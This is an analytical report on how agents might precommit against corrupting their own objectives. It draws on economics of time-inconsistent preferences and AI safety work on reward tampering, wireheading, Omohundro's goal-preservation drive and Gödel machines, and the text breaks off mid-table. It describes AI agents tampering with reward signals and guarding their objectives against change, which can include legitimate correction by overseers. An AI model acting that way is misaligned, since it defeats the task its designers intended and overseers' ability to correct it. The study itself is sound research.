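# Precommitment devices for agents that anticipate corrupting their own objectives

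## The problem and the ideas behind it

A precommitment device is something an agent does now to remove, or make less attractive, an option that its later self would otherwise choose. The standard example is Ulysses at the mast, from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, which Samuel Butler translated into English prose in 1900. In the text reprinted as LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that sailors who listen to the Sirens never get home. He and his crew have to row past them, and he wants to hear the song and still get home. So he stops his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. When he frowns at them to free him, two of the men add stronger ropes. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

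A machine could be in a similar position. A program that can rewrite its own code may foresee that it will one day replace its goal with an easier one, or take over the signal that measures its performance. Can an agent that expects to corrupt its own objective prevent this beforehand, and what reason would it have to try?

The same book of the *Odyssey* has a case that went badly. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to touch the sun-god's cattle, and they keep their word until contrary winds have held them on the island for a month and the food has run out. Then Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, persuades the others that drowning is better than starving. They kill the cattle, and Zeus wrecks the ship. The oath had left the cattle within reach. (It is not a pure case of weakness, since hunger was a new fact and the men had an argument.)

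### Agents and objectives

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what has happened so far. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a loop in which the agent acts, receives an observation from its environment, and acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that maps the whole history of actions and observations to the next action. Its utility function assigns the history at each step a number, between 0 and 1 in the paper's model, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

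Most agents also discount, meaning they count later utility for less than present utility. Usually the agent multiplies utility by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the total is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility three steps away counts for about 0.73 of a unit now.

A reward is a number that an agent receives from outside, like a score, and a reward function is the rule that assigns that number to each state of the world. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its utility at each step is the latest reward. An objective is what an agent acts to achieve, whether it is written as a utility function or a reward function.

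### Reward tampering

A program computes an agent's rewards from sensor data, and people can often update that program through some channel. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" to mean the agent's improper influence on this system, which breaks the link between the reward the agent observes and the task its designers intended. The paper divides reward tampering into two forms.

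In reward-function tampering, an agent changes the rule that determines its reward. People do something similar when they take drugs that raise pleasure directly, whatever else is happening in their lives. Rats did too in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner. They could press a button to fire an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and they pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. In a software example, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

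Reward-input tampering feeds false information to the reward rule without changing the rule itself. A virtual-reality headset does this in a mild and mostly harmless way, by making the wearer's brain respond to surroundings more interesting than the real ones. In the software example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without going anywhere, so it stops driving.

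These definitions depend on the word "improper". A robot that puts a picture in front of its camera has tampered with its input, but one that changes what the camera sees by turning its head has not. The difference lies in what the designers assumed when they built the system, so an observer who knows only the physics of the situation cannot tell tampering from ordinary action. The definitions also exclude agents that exploit a badly designed score. If the designers mistakenly gave a high reward to a useless state, an agent that goes there is exploiting their error without tampering with the system.

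### When there is something to bind against

Three situations look similar from the outside because each ends with an agent doing something its designers or its earlier self would call a failure. They differ in what the agent wants beforehand.

In one, the objective stays the same and only its weights over time shift. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained this with a glass of champagne on September 26. If he gives the champagne its weight because that day is his birthday, the weight will not change as the date approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it will probably grow, and a plan that looked best in the spring may not look best in September. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a case with numbers. Their agent divides any payment by one plus the number of days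 it has to wait. On Monday it compares 16 on Tuesday, worth 16/2 = 8, with 30 on Wednesday, worth 30/3 = 10, and would rather wait. On Tuesday the 16 is there for the taking and worth the full 16, while the 30 is still a day off and worth 15. The agent takes the 16. It has learned nothing since Monday and its tastes are what they were. (Discounting by a constant factor, as with γ above, is the one form that never produces such reversals, as Strotz proved.)

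Replacement is more drastic because the later agent will have a different objective altogether. Everitt and Filan's example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds a bug in the interface that lets it also submit a command setting its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose the program judges this command by its current objective, winning at chess. It can predict that its rewritten self would get the same utility from bad moves as from good ones and would lose, so it has a reason not to run the command. If the program also expects that it might run the command later, by accident or because something has changed it in the meantime, it has a reason to close off the bug now.

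If the program instead judged every future moment by the utility function it would have at that moment, its best move would be the command that sets its utility to 1 at every step. The discounted total would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, and no series of wins could exceed it. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic. It already wants the tampered reward, so it has no reason to bind itself against tampering, and any precaution it did take would be aimed at people who might restore the old function. Similarly, an agent that cares only about the reading on its reward signal has no reason to guard against a faked reading, because it counts as success what its designers consider corruption.

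Self-binding requires a disagreement between the agent now and the agent later. Shifting weights create one, since Monday's agent wants the 30, and so does replacement, since today's chess program wants to win. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent cannot, by definition, just defer to its later self, because an agent that preferred its future preferences would already have them and there would be no disagreement. The agent must also foresee the disagreement. If it plans on Monday as if Tuesday's self will obey, it will face the same problem but have no reason to prepare.

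Ulysses's case is hard to classify. Strotz used Ulysses's order to the crew as the epigraph to a paper about shifting weights, but a song that makes a man forget his home while it lasts looks more like a temporary replacement of his objective. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists passion, preference change and time inconsistency as separate reasons for people to restrict their own freedom. The distinction is useful in practice. Weights shift because time passes, which nobody can prevent, so the agent has to change its later options or the way it discounts. A replacement usually has a particular cause that the agent may be able to block, just as wax in the rowers' ears kept them from hearing the song, so they didn't need to be tied.

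None of this proves that the earlier self should win. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. Strotz suspected that such questions might have no answer, because a person over time is in effect many people with competing claims. But he offered the rule of thumb that a person can judge well how to divide things among future dates if none of those dates is close. By that rule, the crew should obey the Ulysses who has not yet heard the Sirens. The rule suits shifting weights, where distance removes the bias. It helps less with replacement, because the earlier self is as partial to its own objective as the later self will be to the new one. The earlier self may even be wrong to resist, since a correction that the agent's legitimate overseers intend can look from the inside like any other replacement.

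### Where the idea came from

People have long restricted their own future choices, but the theory of self-binding dates from the mid-1950s, when two American economists arrived at it by different routes. Strotz came to it through saving and spending. He wrote that a person who sees that he will not keep to his plan can do one of two things. He can precommit, by removing options or arranging a penalty for his future self, or he can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan that he will actually carry out. Strotz's examples of precommitment were Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest and his own choice to spread his salary over twelve months when he could have had it in nine and earned interest on it. The puzzle for him was why people did not precommit more often, and he explained it by uncertainty. Someone who does not know what he will want, or what opportunities he will have,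 will give something up to keep his options open.

Thomas Schelling came to precommitment through the study of conflict. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a negotiator may gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom to choose. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and later saw it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. By 1993 he had also applied the strategy to problems of self-management, which was Strotz's subject.

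Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) gathered examples of self-binding from many areas of human life, and some from animals. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a second book on the subject, Elster (2000) distinguished reasons for precommitment from devices for it, which he had not done systematically before. Some things, such as anger, can be both, since people bind themselves against anger and also use it to bind themselves so that they get their way.

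Computer scientists encountered the problem when they began to think about machines that could edit themselves. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first, with a design called the Gödel machine that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. His remedy was to have the machine judge imagined futures by its current reward function. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, then predicted that nearly all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from change and protect whatever measures their utility from corruption. These two predictions correspond closely to the two forms of tampering. He allowed for exceptions, and the 2016 paper on self-modification showed how important they are. The prediction holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present objective,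 but it can fail for others. In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy explicitly connected this work to the economists' side of the subject, pointing out that a machine with shifting weights would, in a sense, regard its future selves as other agents. It might try to control them by leaving them less intelligent or less informed, at the risk that they would then make bad decisions.

### Binding oneself and binding others

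Ulysses had himself tied up, but he also put wax in his rowers' ears. Elster makes this remark about politics, where he had come to think that the people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. Similarly, a designer who locks a program's reward code is binding someone else, since both the foresight and the objective that the lock protects are the designer's. The lock may have to hold an agent that already wants the tampered reward and is looking for a way through, and Everitt and Hutter's group doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward machinery would keep working as agents become more capable. An agent that binds itself at least helps to create the restraint, although its later self may try just as hard to escape.

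Schelling's negotiators bind themselves for a different reason, which is to influence the other party. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. This works only if the seller knows about the bet. Otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing, whereas the ropes would have held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens noticed them. A machine might also change its own objective to influence others, for instance by giving itself a visible dislike of yielding to blackmail so that nobody bothers to threaten it. This is a form of bargaining and falls outside the question of how an agent can protect its objective from itself.

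## How naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents plan

### When a plan survives a second look

Anyone who makes a plan for the year can reconsider it next month. Strotz wanted to know when a person who reconsiders, having learned nothing new, will settle on the same plan again. He imagined someone with a fixed stock to consume between date 0 and a final date T. At any date τ, this person picks the path of consumption C(t) that maximizes

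∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction the agent gets at date t from what he consumes then, and λ is the weight he gives it. The weight depends only on the distance between t and the present, and λ(0) = 1. Anything special about a calendar date, such as a birthday, is included in u. So as time passes, u stays tied to calendar dates while the curve of weights moves forward with the present.

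At date 0, the best plan makes the weighted benefit of a little more consumption equal at every date, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. Later the agent repeats the calculation with new weights, because the remaining dates are now closer. He will confirm the old plan only if the relative weights of those dates are unchanged. In Strotz's example, someone in 1956 divides his consumption between 1957 and 1958, which are one and two years away and so have weights λ(1) and λ(2). In 1957 the weights of the same two years are λ(0) and λ(1). For him to agree with his earlier self, λ(2)/λ(1) must equal λ(1)/λ(0). The same must hold for every pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number k. This gives λ(t) = k^t, or exponential discounting, which Strotz called the harmony case.

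Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which divides a payment by one plus the days of waiting, fails this test. On Monday it gives Wednesday two-thirds of the weight it gives Tuesday (1/3 against 1/2), but on Tuesday it gives Wednesday only half. It therefore reverses its choice whenever the Tuesday payment is between half and two-thirds of the Wednesday payment, as it is when the payments are 16 and 30 (about 53%). If the Tuesday payment were 10 or 25 instead, the agent would stick to its plan. An agent with inconsistent discounting still keeps many of its plans and needs protection only when the payoffs fall within such a range.

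Strotz's result also assumes that weight depends on distance alone. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the condition without that assumption. The weight that an agent at date t puts on date s must have the form σ(s)/σ(t), where σ is some fixed function of the calendar date. For example, an agent might give half weight to everything after the end of 2030. These weights are not exponential, but the drop stays at the same date as the agent approaches it, so the agent never changes its mind. Only exponential weights both satisfy Tyson's condition and depend on distance alone.

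### Precommitment and consistent planning

If its discounting is not exponential, a naive agent follows its best plan until it next reconsiders, then switches to a new best plan without expecting to switch again. If it reconsiders continuously, it follows each plan only for an instant. Tyson quotes a 1973 remark by the economist Blackorby and colleagues that the resulting behaviour, in retrospect, "makes no sense from any point of view", meaning that the agent would not have chosen the whole path at any date.

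A precommitted agent uses a device to hold itself to its first plan. Strotz pointed out that people should expect to regret such arrangements later, at least for a moment, since otherwise the precommitment would have had no purpose. His examples include people who join the army, people who marry in order to settle down, and the worker who keeps falling into debt and then tries to default, although the debt was meant to counter the wish to do so.

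A sophisticated agent without a device has to plan consistently, and Strotz thought he had a formula for finding the best plan it would follow. In his formula, the agent replaces its true discount function with the exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment, and then maximizes as usual. But his derivation let each self rearrange consumption only within its own brief turn, without changing the total it left to its successors, which is the main thing each self controls. Tyson recounts that other economists soon found the analysis defective, starting with Robert Pollak in 1968. Pollak gave the agent a limited number of decision dates, solved backward from the last one, and then let the gaps between dates shrink.

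### Present bias with two parameters

Most later work uses a simpler discount function. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, motivate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. The function, which comes from a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak, is

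U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

The factor δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, like γ in the agents described earlier. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every future period relative to the present. If β = 1, the agent is consistent over time. If β is below 1, it has a present bias, and economists call its preferences β-δ preferences. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the present has weight 1 and every later period has weight 1/2. This agent weights any two future dates equally and changes its mind only when the earlier one becomes the present. In the April example, with δ = 1, the person puts off the work if β is below 7/8.

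Foresight alone may not change what an agent with these preferences does. Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has 120 units to consume over three periods, and its satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of the amount consumed. In period 1 it would like to consume 60, 30 and 30. The period-2 self, with 60 left, gives the present twice the weight of the future, so it consumes 40 and leaves 20. A naive agent therefore ends up consuming 60, 40 and 20. A sophisticated agent predicts this but still consumes 60 in the first period, so it follows the same path. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, attribute this result to Pollak, who found that naive and sophisticated agents always consume the same amounts when utility is logarithmic. With logarithmic utility, a bad split of the remainder lowers the agent's total satisfaction by the same amount however large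 the remainder is, so leaving more or less for later cannot reduce the loss. The agent has no better first move unless it can lock away the 30 units meant for the last period.

### An agent that expects to tamper

The following example was invented for this report. An agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 will receive 10 in period 3 if it finishes a task. In period 2, it will be able to tamper with its reward, which would gain it 8 immediately but forfeit the 10. In period 1, it can hand the task to someone more reliable and receive 9 later.

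| Choice | Payoff | Value seen from period 1 | Value seen from period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 10 in period 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tamper | 8 in period 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hand the task over | 9 at a later date | 4.5 | no longer possible |

In period 1, the naive agent values finishing the task at 5 and its other two options at 4 and 4.5, so it plans to finish. In period 2, it values tampering at 8 and finishing at 5, so it tampers. By its period 1 values, this outcome is worth 4 instead of the 5 it planned for.

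The sophisticated agent first predicts what it would do in period 2. It foresees that it would tamper, so it rules out the plan worth 5. Waiting would then yield 4 and handing the task over would yield 4.5, so it hands the task over.

A device that made tampering impossible would restore the plan worth 5. That is 0.5 better than handing the task over, so the sophisticated agent should give up at most 0.5 for the device. If it couldn't hand the task over, the device would be worth 1. The naive agent would give up nothing in either case, because it expects to finish anyway. A device is worth the difference in value between the best plan and the best one the agent could carry out without the device, so it is worth less to an agent that has another good way to avoid the temptation.

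The device could penalize tampering instead of making it impossible. A penalty of more than 3, imposed at the moment of tampering, would be enough, because it would lower the value of tampering from 8 to less than 5, the value of not tampering. A penalty imposed in period 3 would have to be more than 6, because the period-2 self would halve it too.

The agent may also be unsure whether it will tamper. If it puts the probability at p, waiting is worth 5 − p. It should hand over the task if p is more than 0.5, and the device is worth p or 0.5, whichever is smaller. An agent that sees a 10% risk of tampering should therefore give up at most 0.1 in value to get the device, but it shouldn't hand over the task.

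In this example the period-1 agent counts the tampered reward as a real gain, though a smaller and earlier one. This assumption fits an agent whose weights shift. If tampering instead replaced the agent's objective, the period-1 agent would see no value in the 8, and waiting would be worth 0. The device would still be worth only 0.5 to an agent that could hand the task over, but the full 5 to one that couldn't.

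O'Donoghue and Rabin give a similar example in which the agent gives up its best plan to avoid the worst one. A student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, but writing it means missing that day's sports broadcasts, which are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, she would choose Saturday. A sophisticated student with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday. An observer who saw only that she worked early might think she had too much self-control.

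### How accurate the foresight has to be

People seem to fall between the two types. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that people foresee some of their lapses, but they also note that smokers who repeatedly fail to quit keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Sarver's lecture notes *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) describe this middle ground with a second number, β̂, the β that the agent believes it will have in future. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, and a fully naive one has β̂ = 1.

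In the tampering example, the period-2 agent finishes the task if 10β is more than 8, which means β must be above 0.8. An agent whose real β is 0.5 but who believes it will be 0.75 correctly predicts that it will tamper, and hands the task over. If it believes β will be 0.85, it acts just like a naive agent. To plan correctly, the agent only needs to know whether its β will be above 0.8.

Sarver proves more generally that, for any given decision problem, an agent whose belief about itself is close enough to the truth will behave exactly like a sophisticated one. But however small the error, it does great harm in some other problem, where the agent always expects to do a job in the next period and puts it off each time. So an agent that predicts itself well in one setting may be badly wrong in another where delay is slightly more tempting.

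### When foresight makes things worse

In the examples so far, foresight has helped or made no difference, but it can also do harm. In another example by O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The pleasure is immediate, there is no cost, and β = 1/2.

A person without present bias waits for the last film, and a naive person plans to do the same. On the first Saturday, she compares 3 now with 6.5, half the last film's value of 13, and waits. On the second, she compares 5 with 6.5 and waits again. On the third, she compares 8 with 6.5 and sees that week's film.

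The sophisticated person works backwards. On the third Saturday he would see the film worth 8, as the naive person does, because waiting would be worth only 6.5 to him. On the second Saturday he would therefore be choosing between a film worth 5 and the film worth 8 a week later. The later film would be worth only 4 to him then, so he would see the one worth 5. On the first Saturday he is therefore choosing between a film worth 3 and the film worth 5 a week later, which is worth 2.5 to him now. He sees the film worth 3, so he ends up with the worst film on the list, and does worse than the naive person, even though he predicted his own choices perfectly.

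Suppose an agent can tamper in period 1, 2 or 3 for an immediate payoff of 3, 5 or 8, while honest work pays 13 in period 4. A naive agent works honestly for two periods and then tampers. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will tamper in period 3, so it has no reason to wait in period 2. Since it also foresees that it would tamper in period 2, it has no reason to wait in period 1 and tampers then.

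The same reasoning makes a device valuable. From period 1, the honest plan is worth 6.5 and immediate tampering 3, so the agent should give up as much as 3.5 to rule out tampering altogether. Even a weaker device that only blocked tampering before period 3 would be worth 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point about the films, where the sophisticated person would willingly commit himself to either of the two best. Telling an agent about its future lapses without giving it a way to prevent them could therefore make them happen sooner.

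The argument works only if the present agent values the tampered payoff. The chess program that judges everything by its current objective gains nothing by setting its own utility to 1, now or later. Even if it predicted that it would run that command in an hour, it would still prefer an hour of good chess to none. The risk arises in agents that already place some value on the tampered reward and would rather have it now than soon.

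It also matters whether the reward or the loss comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin reuse the four films for someone who has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film, an immediate loss of 3, 5, 8 or 13. Without present bias, the person would write the report on the first Saturday. The naive person keeps putting it off and misses the best film. The sophisticated person sees on the second Saturday that if he delays further he will miss the film worth 13, so he writes the report then and loses only 5. In both versions the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one because he expects less from waiting. This helps when the problem is procrastination but hurts when it is taking a reward too soon.

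O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the harm can be large even when the bias is tiny. Suppose β = 0.9 and a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% in each of 50 periods. A self that expects the next one to take the reward values waiting at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the reward now, so it takes the reward immediately. The sophisticated agent applies this reasoning back from the last period through 49 steps, each decided by a 1% difference, and so takes the reward in the first period and gets 1. The naive agent always expects to wait until the end, but takes the reward one period early and gets about 97. When costs are immediate, the naive agent can instead suffer a large loss through many small delays.

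O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking the unwinding too literally. In repeated games between two players, a little uncertainty about the other player can keep cooperation going for a long time, and they suspect that something similar could happen between selves. A person who waited last week might take it as a sign that he will wait next week. But this requires him to be unsure of his own β, and the selves near the end might still give in and lose a lot. The result also depends on the agent having only one thing to do. In another of their examples, rewards of 6, 11 and 21 are available in three periods and the agent, again with β = 1/2, has to take two of them. If it takes the 6, its next self will take the 11. If it waits, it will have to take both the 11 and the 21, so waiting acts as a commitment device. The sophisticated agent therefore waits and gets 32, while the naive agent takes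 the first two and gets 17.

### A game between selves

In all these examples, the sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players whose choices it can predict but not control. Economists now define consistent planning this way, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium between selves. In such an equilibrium, each self has a choice for every situation it could face, and no self would gain by changing its choice, given what the later selves will do.

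If the game has a last period and each self has a finite number of options, such a plan always exists. The agent finds the last self's best choice, then the best choice of the self before it, and so on. If two options tie, the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Peleg and Yaari (1973) showed that this method can fail when a self can choose any amount in a continuous range. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a version of Peleg and Yaari's example with β = 1/2, δ = 1 and four periods.

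In period 1, the agent picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ, so it would like γ to be small. In period 2, it can consume either 0.4 or 1. If it consumes 0.4, it is sure of 1 in each of the last two periods. If it consumes 1, its period-3 self can choose either γ in period 3 and nothing in period 4, or nothing in period 3 and 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self values the delayed 1 at 0.5, so it takes γ if γ is above 0.5 and waits otherwise. The period-2 self consumes 1 if its successor will wait, which gives it 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If its successor would take γ, it does better with the safe option, worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The period-1 self prefers the safe option and can bring it about by setting γ above 0.5, which gives it 2.2 − γ. If γ is 0.5 or less, it gets 2 − γ, which is at most 1.6.

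So the period-1 self wants γ to be above 0.5 but as close to it as possible. Choosing 0.51 gives it 1.69, and choosing 0.501 gives it 1.699. At exactly 0.5, the period-3 self is indifferent and waits under the tie-breaking rule, so the value drops to 1.5. The period-1 self therefore has no best choice. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that similar failures arise for a broad class of preferences whenever choices are continuous and there are more than three periods.

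The missing optimum does not matter much for a machine, because a computer works with a finite list of numbers and can pick the best one. The discontinuity next to it is more troubling, because a tiny error in predicting the period-3 self would change what every self does. Peleg and Yaari's solution was to look for an equilibrium in which a self's choice can depend on the history of options it has faced, so that a tie need not always be broken the same way. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this often makes behaviour change abruptly when the options change only slightly.

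There may also be several consistent plans, and then the agent's successive selves have to expect the same one. Sarver describes an agent with no deadline that would like to put off a task by one period but not by two. One consistent plan is to do the task in odd periods, and another is to do it in even periods. If the agent expects to follow the even plan during odd periods and the odd plan during even periods, it always expects to act in the next period and never does. Each belief would be reasonable if the agent stuck to it. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, study the same kind of equilibrium in continuous time and find signs that non-constant discount rates can leave the level at which a saver's wealth finally settles undetermined.

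### Computing a consistent plan

A naive agent can become sophisticated by observing its own behaviour. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) gives an algorithm for this in problems where an agent must decide when to stop, such as when to sell a share or leave a casino. In each round, the agent records what it did at every point. In the next round, it chooses its best action at each point, assuming that its later selves will behave as recorded. It repeats this until its behaviour no longer changes.

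With dates numbered from 0 to T, this takes at most T − 1 rounds. At date T the agent has to stop. At date T − 1 it has no later decision to mispredict, so a naive agent already makes the sophisticated choice. The first round corrects the choice at date T − 2, because the record of later choices is now right. Each further round corrects the choice for at least one earlier date.

In the four-film example with T = 3, the naive person would at first wait on the first two Saturdays and go on the third, to the film worth 8. After one round of learning, she knows she would go on the third Saturday, so she would go on the second instead, to the film worth 5. On the first Saturday she still relies on the old record, in which she sees the film worth 8, so she waits. After the second round, she also knows she would go on the second Saturday, so she goes on the first, to the film worth 3. Each round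 of learning makes her worse off in the long run, taking her from 8 to 5 to 3.

The same procedure has an odder result for the report. The naive person starts by waiting until the end. After one round, she fears missing the best film and writes the report on the first Saturday, as someone with no present bias would. After the second round, she knows that she would write it on the second Saturday anyway, so she puts it off for a week and is worse off than when she was only partly sophisticated.

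Hu and Zhou measure an agent's inconsistency by the number of rounds. Their main examples involve gamblers who exaggerate small probabilities, which also causes inconsistency. Such a gambler may plan to stop if he loses and carry on if he wins, and then do the opposite. In a five-period game, strong distortion took two rounds to correct, compared with one for mild distortion.

In the tampering example, one round is enough. The agent tampers, sees that it has done so, and hands the task over next time. This assumes that the agent gets another round and still has its original objective. If tampering permanently replaces that objective, the agent will no longer want to use what it learned. It would have to simulate the rounds beforehand, or learn from the failures of other agents like it.

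Standard reinforcement learning methods have a similar problem because they rely on the principle that the later part of the best plan is also the best plan for the later self. Lesmana and Pun (2021) explain in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* that when this principle holds, a better action at a later step improves the whole plan, so a program can keep making such changes until none are left. For an inconsistent agent, a change that is better by the later self's standards may be worse by the earlier self's. In the tampering example, switching from finishing to tampering raises the value from 5 to 8 in period 2 but lowers it from 5 to 4 in period 1.

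Lesmana and Pun's solution, backward policy iteration, changes what counts as an improvement. The program compares plans starting from the last action, as a dictionary orders words starting from the first letter. It improves the last action first, then the one before it given the last, and so on back to the start. It also has to track separate values, because the value used to predict a later self's choice differs from the value of that choice to an earlier self. They prove that the plan steadily improves by this ordering and that the process ends in an equilibrium between selves. They tested the method on an investment problem in which the investor wants high average wealth and low variance, a goal that can produce inconsistency without any unusual discounting.

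Lesmana and Pun argue that a consistent plan is sometimes preferable to precommitment even when both are possible. If the world differs from what the agent expected, a precommitted agent may be stuck with a plan that no longer makes sense, whereas a consistent planner can reconsider. They think this matters for a program that acts for a person and has to keep learning. A good precommitted plan can include instructions for events the agent foresees as possible, so the argument applies mainly to events it doesn't foresee. An agent that stays free to reconsider also gives up the gains from precommitment. In the film example, it gets a value of 3 instead of 13.

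Their method also requires knowing from the start how the agent's preferences will change. For β-δ preferences, a single number describes this change. An agent that fears an unknown fault will replace its objective has no such number. It can't describe its later self's goals, so it can't calculate what that self will do.

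## When an agent will choose to change its own objective

Some replacements of an agent's objective happen only if the agent carries them out itself. These are easier to predict than replacements caused by an unknown fault, because the agent still has its old objective when it decides.

### Omohundro's argument and the Gödel machine

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk based on *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2009) says that nearly every agent would decide against changing its own objective. A system that makes its own code faster benefits for the rest of its existence, but one that slightly changes its goals may behave badly, as judged by its original goals, for just as long. In his example, a malicious agent gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The changed agent would work against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it.

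Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his conclusion that machines will preserve their utility functions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its function. A function might refer to itself, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero, and then the best way to maximize it is to overwrite it. Storage might take so many resources that the machine benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. Or a machine might change its function to value revenge, even when revenge would harm the machine itself, and show the new function to a rival so that the rival believes the threat. He thought the first two unlikely in practice. His general conclusion became standard, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation among the aims that agents with very different goals will share.

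Five years before Omohundro's paper, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with this caution built in. One part of the program interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, available information about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The machine rewrites its code only after the searcher proves that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so switching now must have higher expected utility than waiting for a possibly better rewrite.

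The same rule protects the utility function. The machine may replace the function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. It must therefore pass up good rewrites whose benefits it can't prove, and by Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The rule also doesn't protect software that adds no utility. Schmidhuber notes that if a task rewards pressing a pleasure button as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

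### Choosing an action and a successor

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a model to find out where it fails. In their 2016 paper, every action has two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1})

The first part, ǎ_t, is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move. The second is the policy it will use to choose its next action. An agent avoids modifying itself by choosing the policy it already has. In a second version of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, u_{t+1}, which its successor then acts to maximize.

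Modifying the utility function and modifying the policy are almost interchangeable. A new utility function changes the policy, because the successor adopts whatever policy suits that function. An agent can also install any policy by choosing a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the latest action follows that policy and 0 otherwise. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a program that plays differently after a hundred games may still be following one fixed rule for choosing a move based on its whole history.

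The model gives agents more power than they would really have, since they can install any successor on their menu at any step. Everitt and colleagues did this on purpose, because if an agent with such powers doesn't want to use them harmfully, a similar agent with fewer powers won't either.

What an agent chooses depends on how it values the future, and the paper compares three ways of doing so. Let h_t be the history up to and including step t, and u_t the utility function the agent has when it decides. The three values are:

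Hedonistic: E_ig[u_{t+1}(h_t) + γu_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …]

Ignorant: E_ig[u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + …]

Realistic: E_re[u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + …]

E_ig is an average over futures in which the agent's present policy picks every later action, even if the agent has just replaced that policy. E_re is an average over futures in which each action comes from whatever policy is in force by then. So the hedonistic agent judges each moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The other two judge everything by the function they have now, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a changed successor will behave differently. The ignorant agent resembles the economists' naive agent, and the realistic agent has the foresight of a sophisticated one. (Later papers call designs of these two kinds TI-ignoring and TI-considering.)

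The chess program from earlier has a bug that lets it send a command setting its own utility to 1. Suppose good moves earn it 0.6 per step on average, random moves earn 0.1, and γ = 0.9. The program can send the command along with one last good move.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves from | Value of keeping its function | Value of setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function in force at each step | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
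| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
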